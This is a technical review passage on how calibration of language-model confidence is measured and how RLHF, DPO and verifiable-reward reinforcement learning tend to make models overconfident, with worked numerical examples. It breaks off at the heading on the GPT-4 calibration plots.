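# Calibration loss in language models after RLHF and reasoning reinforcement learning

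## What calibration means and how a model's confidence is read

Calibration is how closely the confidence in a set of answers matches the share that are right. A weather service is well calibrated if rain falls on about 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance of rain. Large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every possible next token. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

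Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, which yields a base model. Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into a chat assistant or a solver of mathematics and programming problems. Base models are often close to calibrated on short questions, while many studies report overconfidence after post-training. The suspected causes are two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn high scores. The scores come from human preferences in one kind and from an automatic check of whether the answer is right in the other. It is less clear how much of the calibration loss either kind causes, and how much comes from other stages or from the way researchers read confidence.

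Calibration matters in practice because it helps users tell which answers are likely to be wrong. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) compare two models that are both right 90% of the time. If one model's confidence tracks correctness, a user can pick out most of its wrong answers and check them, whereas the other model's wrong answers can't be told apart from its right ones.

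### Calibration and accuracy

The language-model literature took its formal definition from work on image and document classifiers, in particular from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{p}$ for the confidence attached to an answer. Perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

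Out of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right.

Calibration does not require accuracy. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer, while a stronger model gets 90 right and assigns 0.99 to every answer. The weaker model is perfectly calibrated, and the stronger one is overconfident by nine percentage points. However, the weaker model's confidence is of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones, since it is the same for both.

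Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer at confidence 0.8 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because even a calibrated model should get about one in five such answers wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) also defines calibration relative to a particular set of questions, so a model may be calibrated on trivia but miscalibrated on school mathematics.

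### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

No test set holds enough answers at a confidence of exactly 0.83 to check the condition there. Researchers therefore sort the answers into confidence bins, often ten of them (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

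$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. It gets 42 of the first group and 24 of the second right. Accuracy in the upper bin is 42/60 = 0.70, which is 0.20 below the model's confidence. Accuracy in the lower bin is 24/40 = 0.60, which matches its confidence. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

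A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.6, 0.6), and one well below it, at (0.9, 0.7). Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents. If only 5% of the answers had been in the upper bin, at the same 70% accuracy, the points would not move, but the ECE would be 0.01.

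The choice of bins affects the ECE. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins that each hold the same number of predictions. With equal widths, nearly all of a very confident model's answers may fall in the top bin, where opposite errors can cancel. Suppose half the answers in that bin have confidence 0.92 and are always right, while the other half have confidence 0.98 and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though confidence is off by 0.08 in each half. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the ECE. In a bin of a dozen answers, chance alone creates a gap between confidence and accuracy, and because the formula takes absolute values, these gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling.

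### Brier score, AUROC and positive calibration error

ECE has a cheap route to zero: attach the overall accuracy to every answer. The Brier score closes that route in part. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Consider one answer whose true chance of being right is $q$, with a reported confidence of $p$. The expected score is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes exactly when $p = q$. A score whose expected value is best under an honest report of the true probability is a proper scoring rule, and the Brier score is the standard example. The term $q(1-q)$ remains even for a perfect forecaster; it is smallest for answers that are nearly sure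 to be right or nearly sure to be wrong, so the Brier score rewards telling the two apart as well as calibration.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.2 from every confidence leaves it unchanged.

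The 100 answers from the example show how the measures can diverge. The first row below uses the original confidences. The second lowers the upper bin's confidence to that bin's accuracy, and the third sets every answer's confidence to the overall accuracy of 66%.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
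| 0.7 on 60 answers, 0.6 on 40 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 on all 100 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

Correcting the upper bin removes all the calibration error without changing the ranking. A constant confidence of 0.66 also gives an ECE of 0, but its ranking is no better than chance and its Brier score is slightly worse.

ECE uses absolute gaps, so it counts underconfidence and overconfidence equally. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports positive calibration error (PCE), which uses the same formula but sums only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Both are 0.12 in the original example. If 32 of the 40 answers at confidence 0.6 had been right, that bin would be underconfident by 0.20, and the ECE would rise to 0.20 while the PCE stayed at 0.12.

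### How rising accuracy lowers ECE

Post-training usually changes both accuracy and confidence, and ECE measures only the gap between them. Suppose a model assigns 0.95 confidence to every answer before and after training, while its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.20 because it gives fewer wrong answers, even though it still assigns 0.95 confidence to each wrong answer.

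ECE can fall even when confidence rises. If the same model had started at a confidence of 0.90, training would have added five points of confidence and fifteen of accuracy, and the ECE would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.20.

Ma and colleagues report PCE because of this weakness of ECE during reinforcement learning. PCE only partly fixes it. PCE leaves underconfident bins out of the sum, but every answer in both cases above is overconfident, so PCE equals ECE and falls with it. The Brier score also falls in the fixed-confidence case, from 0.363 to 0.228. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately, before and after training, shows which of the two changed. A harder test set lowers accuracy, which raises the ECE of an overconfident model even if its confidence has not changed, so ECE values from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

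### Three ways to read confidence

All these formulas take a confidence number as input. A classifier outputs one, but a language model outputs text, so researchers have to decide how to get the number.

Token-probability confidence uses the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where one token, the letter of an option, stands for the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues give the model a question such as who was the first US president, label the options (A), (B) and (C), and read the probability of each letter as the next token. For open questions, they also use an indirect version called P(True). The model first proposes an answer, then they ask it in a second prompt whether that answer is true or false, and they use the probability of "True" as the confidence. Both methods require access to the model's internal probabilities,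 which open models offer and many commercial services restrict.

The confidence score depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that the same answer gets a different score after a bare question than after a prompt that also asks for a confidence estimate. They add that the confidence and the correctness label must both refer to the model's own answer, not the dataset's reference answer, a rule that is easy to break in practice.

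Agreement confidence can be measured by repeated sampling, without access to the model's internal probabilities. In the procedure of Nakkiran and colleagues, the researcher draws many answers to one question at temperature 1, where the model samples tokens from its unmodified probabilities. A second language model then reduces each answer to a short canonical form, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. The researcher takes the largest group's share of the samples as the confidence and marks that group's answer right or wrong. If 7 of 10 samples mean Paris, 2 Rome and 1 Berlin, the confidence is 0.7. Repeated sampling takes extra computation, and the result depends on how well the second model judges which answers mean the same. With ten samples, the confidence can change only in steps of 0.1.

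Stated confidence, usually called verbalized confidence in papers, is a number or phrase that the model writes on request, such as "I am 80% sure". It requires only a prompt, works with any model, and is the only one of these readings that an ordinary user sees. But the number is generated text and is not calculated from the probability of the answer that precedes it. *ConfTuner* (2025) stresses that a string like "Confidence: 80%" is a token sequence, and that standard training does not explicitly teach a model to produce the right one.

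Training can damage one reading of a model's confidence without affecting another. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If post-training teaches it to answer in one word, the token-probability confidence of "Paris" rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Agreement confidence stays at 0.9, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. Or suppose training doesn't change any answer's probability but teaches the model to end its answers with "95%". Stated confidence becomes useless, but the other two readings stay the same.

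Measures of a model's confidence can also disagree when the model writes out its reasoning. If 6 of 10 sampled solutions to a problem end in 12 and 4 end in 15, agreement among the samples gives a confidence of 0.6 in 12. Yet the final number in each solution may have a token probability near 0.99, because the reasoning before it has already settled the result. A claim that some method "hurts calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

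### Long answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text so far:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For a one-letter answer, this is the probability of the letter. For longer answers, it shrinks with every token. If each token has probability 0.95, an answer of 20 tokens has probability 0.36 and one of 200 tokens about 0.00004, though the longer answer may be just as likely to be right. Length can also depend on difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues observe that harder programming problems naturally call for longer solutions.

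A common correction is to take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which would be 0.95 for both of those answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpret this as assuming that uncertainty does not, on average, depend on length, which is true for some tasks but not others. The mean can also overcorrect. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, describe how raw products make long outputs look uncertain, while per-token averages tend to make them look certain. One reason, according to *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), is that tokens late in a long response tend to have higher probabilities than early ones.

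Taking the geometric mean of token probabilities can also dilute the uncertainty in a long answer. Suppose that in a 200-token answer, grammar and context nearly force 199 tokens, each with probability close to 1, and a single token carries the actual claim, with probability 0.5. The geometric mean is about 0.997, whereas a one-token answer with the same uncertainty would score 0.5. A geometric mean is not the probability of any event, and Kim and Kang caution that ECE treats the score as a probability of being right, which it need not be. A large ECE on long answers may therefore come as much from the averaging as from the model.

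Apart from length, wording also makes confidence hard to read, because a model's probability for one answer is split among different phrasings. In a worked example by Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, so their shared meaning has probability 0.9. For a short factual answer, a researcher can calculate this sum or estimate it by sampling. A paragraph has too many paraphrases to list, and Vashurin and colleagues note that the models used to judge similarity of meaning learned mostly from shorter texts and are less reliable on long ones. Asking the model to state its confidence avoids this sum, but a single "90%" after a page of text doesn't make clear which claims it covers.

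Correctness also gets harder to define, especially for essays, which have no single final result to check or compare. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final number or run the code, and agreement confidence can be measured by grouping long solutions by their final result.

### The stages of training and the signal in each

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a full training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and that sequence is a fair guide to the usual order of training stages.

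Pre-training uses text from the web, books, papers and code, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so every token provides a training signal. Olmo 3 then has two shorter phases of the same kind, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering data and one on long documents. The first includes some instructions and worked reasoning, so even a "base model" may have been trained on material that resembles post-training data.

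The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on pairs of a prompt and an example response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the loss as still next-token prediction. The model is given one response to imitate and no information about how good other responses would have been.

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons between answers rather than from examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each answer gets a single score, which estimates how much people would like it, not whether it is true. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and reinforcement learning, and instead trains the language model directly on pairs of answers to raise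 the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

The last stage in this order is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. It keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. For a math problem, the program compares the model's answer with the known solution and gives a fixed reward if they match and 0 otherwise. When the fixed reward is 1, this is a binary correctness reward. The model's confidence doesn't affect the reward for right or wrong answers, so a right answer receives 1 whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

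An algorithm converts these rewards into changes to the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) contrasts the two most common choices. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward and compares each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no second network and samples a group of answers to the same question. In the form Ma and colleagues give, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 2 of 8 answers are right, the average is 0.25, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 are right, the group has no differences in correctness to learn from.

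Each training stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so comparing a base model with its released chat version shows only the combined effect of all the stages. Ettinger and colleagues release the Olmo 3 checkpoints saved at the end of each stage, which makes a stage-by-stage comparison possible. They also release Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR without fine-tuning or preference training.

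## What the training objectives predict

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning minimize log loss on token prediction, while RLHF and RLVR maximize a score. When a model can't answer a question with certainty, the probabilities that minimize log loss differ from those that maximize the score.

### Why token prediction favours calibration

Take a large set of questions that a model cannot tell apart. Answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If the model gives A the probability $p$ every time, its average log loss is

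$$L(p) = -0.7 \ln p - 0.3 \ln (1-p).$$

The expected loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. It rises to 0.76 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. In general, the expected loss is lowest when the probability of A equals the share of cases in which A is right, so log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. However, log loss penalizes wrong answers near certainty more heavily. The loss for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, while the squared error is close to 1 in both cases.

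The argument extends to whole answers because the log loss of an answer is the sum of the log losses of its tokens. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain that minimizing log loss brings the model's probabilities as close as possible to the frequencies in the training data. If those data are representative of the task, the model will be calibrated.

A model can be calibrated without reaching the minimum loss, which no real model does. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering its confidence to 60% on that group would cut the log loss by about 0.02 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no such adjustment to its confidence levels would lower its loss there. The theorem also covers agreement confidence, since an adjustment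 can change the probabilities of all the phrasings of an answer together. To apply the theorem to actual base models, they assume, plausibly but without proof, that pre-training finds every such improvement that is easy to learn.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion using a single adjustment. They take all responses whose probability under the model exceeds a threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the absolute value of the loss's slope with respect to $s$ equals the gap between the share of the model's output that falls in this group and the share of real text that does. If the gap isn't zero, a slightly different $s$ would lower the loss. They point out that a small gap at one threshold is a weaker property than a low ECE.

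If the calibrated model in the example samples its answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, it is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate of calibrated base models for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

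### Where the guarantee stops

Log loss fits a model to its training text, which may be false. If most web pages on a subject repeat a misconception, a model with low loss gives that misconception a high probability, and its confidence on a test about the subject will be too high. The calibration guarantee also depends on the loss on the test questions, not on the training examples. Supervised fine-tuning often makes several passes over a fairly small data set, and a model that memorizes the data can have almost no training loss but still be overconfident on new questions.

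Fine-tuning data can also come from the model itself. Xie and colleagues, for example, sample solutions to school mathematics problems from a model and train it on the correct ones. How developers filter such samples affects calibration, even when the loss stays the same. Suppose the model that gives A probability 0.7 and B probability 0.3 answers each question many times, and the developers keep every correct sample. Correct A answers make up 49% of all samples and correct B answers 9%, so A makes up 84% of the fine-tuning data. Log loss then pulls the model's confidence in A towards 0.84, although A is correct for only 70% of the questions. If the developers instead keep one correct sample per question, A makes up 70% of the data and the model stays calibrated.

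Nakkiran and colleagues' mechanism is less likely to work for written-out reasoning. It requires a model to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes the first token, because any adjustment to the final answer has to start there. A model can probably do this for a trivia question, but the result of a long calculation usually depends on steps the model has not yet produced. To test the idea, they trained small sets of additional weights on base models of five sizes to predict each model's own answers to school mathematics problems, for three styles of response. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated. This is a correlation over fifteen combinations of size and style, but it fits the theory.

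The theory does not predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident. When a base model reasons step by step, its wrong solutions can scatter over several different answers, so the most common answer might appear in only 60% of samples and still be right nearly every time. Agreement confidence is then too low, which affects how later reinforcement learning changes calibration.

### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

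Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, the reference. To keep the new model close to it, developers often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the reference probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the new probability, $\bar r(y)$ for the expected reward and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes

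$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\bar r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)} + \beta \ln Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{\bar r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities $\pi^*(y)$ sum to 1. The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is the reference probability times the exponential of the expected reward divided by $\beta$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) contains the derivation for $\beta = 1$, and *SuperHF* (2023) has the result for any $\beta$. Both are about learned reward models, but nothing in the algebra depends on where the reward comes from.

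For two answers, the formula is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} + \frac{\bar r(A) - \bar r(B)}{\beta}.$$

With a binary correctness reward, the expected reward of each answer to the earlier questions is its chance of being right. The reference model is calibrated and assigns probability 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, so the log-odds of A are 0.85 and the expected rewards differ by 0.4. At $\beta = 1$, training adds 0.4 to the log-odds, which raises the probability of A to 0.78. At $\beta = 0.1$, it adds 4, which raises the probability to 0.992. A is still right 70% of the time, so the trained model is overconfident by 8 percentage points in the first case and 29 in the second.

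Training also raises the accuracy of sampled answers, from 58% to 69.7% at $\beta = 0.1$. All of that gain comes from sampling B less often, since the model has learned nothing about which questions have B as their answer.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and the reward as new evidence. On that interpretation, the example counts the same evidence twice, because the reference probability of 0.7 already reflects how often A is right and the reward multiplies it by a factor based on the same fact.

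However, rising confidence is not always a mistake. If training teaches the model to distinguish between the questions, then on each question one answer has an expected reward near 1 and the other near 0, and a probability near 1 for the first is correct. Some sharpening also helps an underconfident reference. If the reference had given A a probability of only 0.6, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ would be 0.69, which is almost exactly right, while at $\beta = 0.1$ it would overshoot to 0.988.

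Actual training runs may end far from the optimum, and some use no KL penalty, as when Ma and colleagues set its weight to 0. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. An idealized update shows why the two can be similar. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every answer by $e^{\eta \bar r(y)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $n$ steps, the result is the same formula with $1/(n\eta)$ in place of $\beta$. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of A would be 0.78 after 10 steps and 0.992 after 100. PPO and GRPO don't follow this rule exactly, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also add a bias. But the rule is consistent with Xie and colleagues' point that,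 under both algorithms, even a slight advantage can push an answer close to certainty over many updates.

### Why one temperature only roughly repairs the damage

If sharpening only stretches the log-odds, temperature scaling should be able to shrink them again. It divides each answer's log-probability by a constant $T$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example at $\beta = 0.1$, the log-odds rose from 0.85 to 4.85, so a temperature of about 5.7 restores the probability of 0.7.

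The temperature needed varies between questions. The rows below show the same training applied to groups of two-answer questions on which the reference model was calibrated at different confidence levels.

| Reference probability of A (and share of cases in which A is right) | Probability after training at β = 0.1 | Temperature that restores it | Probability at temperature 5.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
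| 0.60 | 0.917 | 5.9 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 5.7 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 4.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999994 | 3.1 | 0.93 |

The difference in expected reward can't exceed 1, so training adds at most $1/\beta$ to the log-odds, here 10. The reference model's log-odds have no such limit, so training increases them by a smaller proportion on easy questions, where they are already large. A temperature that suits the uncertain questions therefore leaves the model underconfident on the easy ones, and a single temperature fitted to a whole test set is a compromise between the two. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried correcting an RLHF model with a single temperature.

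Training preserves the order of the rows, since a row with a higher reference probability still has a higher probability afterwards. In this idealized case, a binary correctness reward worsens calibration without affecting AUROC.

### The limit without any penalty

As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero in the example, the probability of A approaches 1 and the overconfidence approaches 30 points. In Proposition 4.1, Ma and colleagues state that when training has no penalty and no term that rewards entropy (the spread of the distribution), any optimal solution puts probability 1 on a single correct trajectory, meaning one complete response with its reasoning. They present this as the reason RLVR causes overconfidence.

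The proposition assumes one fixed question, a reward of 1 or 0 for the complete response, and a model that can represent any distribution over responses. It describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Even under these assumptions, the wording is too strong, because the proposition's proof in the appendix shows that every distribution confined to correct responses earns the maximum reward. A model that spreads its probability over a thousand correct responses is therefore as optimal as one that puts it all on a single correct response. The KL formula leads to one of the spread-out solutions. All correct responses to the question have the same reward, so as $\beta$ goes to zero they keep their relative probabilities and the probability of a wrong response goes to zero.

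In practice, training may still concentrate probability on a few responses. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) claims that maximizing expected reward can produce models that put much of their probability on a single output.

The collapsed model in the proposition gives one response with probability 1, and that response is right, so the model is not overconfident on the question it was trained on. Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence arises on similar questions. A model's scores for its possible outputs change smoothly as the question changes, so a model that is nearly certain on a training question will be nearly certain on similar ones. But whether a response is correct can change abruptly, for instance when a single number in the problem is different. This is a reasonable account of how confident errors arise on new questions, but Ma and colleagues don't prove how often they occur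 or how large the resulting ECE would be. The example with A and B is more direct. There the model can't tell the questions apart and A's expected reward is strictly higher, so the only optimum is to answer A with probability 1, which is wrong 30% of the time.

### Learned rewards and preference losses

The reward enters the KL formula only as an expected value, so a learned reward model sharpens a language model in the same way that a program that checks answers does. If a reward model scores A 4 points higher than B and $\beta$ is 1, the log-odds of A over B rise by 4 and the probability of A becomes 0.992, as before.

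A binary correctness reward always shifts probability towards the answer that is right more often, whereas a learned reward may shift it towards a fluent or familiar answer that is usually wrong. If the reward model scores B higher by 2 points at $\beta = 1$, the probability of B rises from 0.3 to 0.76, although B is right only 30% of the time. With a learned reward, the size of the reward difference also no longer depends on how often an answer is right, so training can disturb the ranking of confidences as well as their level.

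The DPO objective leads to much the same place. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. This too is a log loss and a proper scoring rule. As Xie and colleagues observe, though, it fits the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and the probability of producing an answer is free to move away from it.

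The amount can be large. If people prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the expression inside $\sigma$ equals the log-odds of 0.7, which is 0.85, so training adds $0.85/\beta$ to the log-odds of the reference. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference that gives both answers the same probability, the trained model gives A a probability of 0.7, which matches the human preference. If the reference already gives A 0.7, the trained model gives it 0.84 at $\beta = 1$ and more than 0.999 at $\beta = 0.1$. When each pair appears in the data only once, with a single winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, so it has no minimum.

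In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this outcome "preference collapse", meaning that the model favours the preferred answer by more than people do. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice tests, where an aligned model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right. The algebra supports the collapse for pairs of answers from the training data, but its extension to multiple-choice tests is an empirical claim.

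Sharpening therefore isn't unique to binary rewards, so a calibration loss after RLVR doesn't by itself show that the binary reward caused it.

### Stated confidence

All of these derivations concern the probabilities of answers, and they don't cover a confidence score that the model writes after its answer. A binary correctness reward doesn't depend on that score, so once the answer is written, every score has the same expected reward. On average, training therefore doesn't push the model towards any particular score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) likewise classifies the correctness-only reward as having no bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

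Stated confidence can still change during training. Each update uses a limited number of samples, so a confidence number that happened to follow several right answers becomes more likely by chance. The same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the number, so changes to the reasoning or the answer can also change the number. If the prompt asks for the number before the answer, the number can influence the answer, and training may then make numbers that tend to precede right answers more likely. Each of these effects can raise or lower stated confidence. A learned reward model, by contrast, scores the whole text and can directly reward confident or hesitant wording.

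A model's initial stated confidence may matter more than any drift during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three base models put most of their stated confidence on a few high values before reinforcement learning, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. Such a distribution is hard to change because the other values are rarely sampled. A model that writes "30%" in one response out of a hundred has only an 8% chance of producing it in a group of eight, and the expected update to a value shrinks in proportion to its probability. The paper found this concentration even in training with a reward for calibration, which lowered the ECE mainly by moving probability among the dominant values. A binary correctness reward doesn't reward calibration, so high stated confidence could persist uncorrected.

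### Guessing and overconfidence

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scores also favor guessing over abstaining. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

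Their argument is mainly about benchmarks and the pressure they put on developers. It applies just as well to a binary correctness reward in training, which is why *Reaching Beyond the Mode* lists the incentive to guess as a key limitation of RLVR.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then has an expected score of $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if it answers when $p > t$ and abstains otherwise at every threshold, which doesn't require it to state its confidence as a number.

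An incentive to guess does not necessarily destroy calibration. A model can guess on every question and still be perfectly calibrated, for example if it names a date for every birthday it doesn't know and attaches a confidence of 0.3% to each one. Kalai and colleagues mention an answer of this type, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", and object only that it sounds unnatural. A model can also abstain often and still be badly overconfident. It could decline half of all questions and claim 99% confidence on the rest while getting a fifth of them wrong. FAR.AI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk by Vempala, a co-author of the paper, conflates the incentive to guess with the loss of calibration. It describes post-training as penalizing "I don't know" as much as an error, "destroying calibration and incentivizing confident guessing".

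A binary correctness reward encourages guessing, but it doesn't encourage misstating confidence. If wrong answers replace "I don't know" after training, that isn't evidence of miscalibration unless the model's confidence in those answers has also been measured.

### Predictions that measurements can test

If the training objective causes the calibration loss, token-probability and agreement confidence should stay roughly calibrated through pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on representative data, then become too high during preference training or reinforcement learning. A large calibration loss already present after supervised fine-tuning would suggest memorization or the choice of fine-tuning data as the cause. Reinforcement learning should harm calibration more with more updates or a weaker KL penalty, and most on questions where the model was initially unsure.

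Binary and learned rewards should both sharpen the model's output distribution, but they should affect the ranking of answers differently. Training with a binary correctness reward should mostly preserve AUROC, and a temperature above 1 should then remove much of the calibration error, though it would leave some underconfidence on easy questions. A learned reward can favour wrong answers, and no temperature can correct that. If models trained only on preferences were well calibrated and models trained on binary rewards were not, that would be good evidence that binary rewards are especially harmful to calibration.

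The base model's initial calibration should also matter. A model that is underconfident when it reasons step by step should become better calibrated early in reinforcement learning, and become overconfident only if training continues for long enough. Two studies of the same algorithm could therefore report opposite effects and both be correct.

Training with a binary correctness reward should not shift stated confidence consistently in either direction. Stated confidence may rise in one run and fall in another, and it need not move with token probabilities. If it stays high and fixed, rising accuracy alone will lower its ECE. The same reward should make abstention rarer, whether stated confidence rises or falls.

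## Calibration curves before and after RLHF

The best-known evidence that RLHF harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which compare the base model with the post-trained model. Anthropic had reported a similar loss in its models in 2022, and academic groups later made the same comparison on small open models. All of these models date from 2022 and 2023, before RLVR became a standard stage of training, so the results concern training on human preferences, not on binary correctness rewards.

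### The GPT-4 plots

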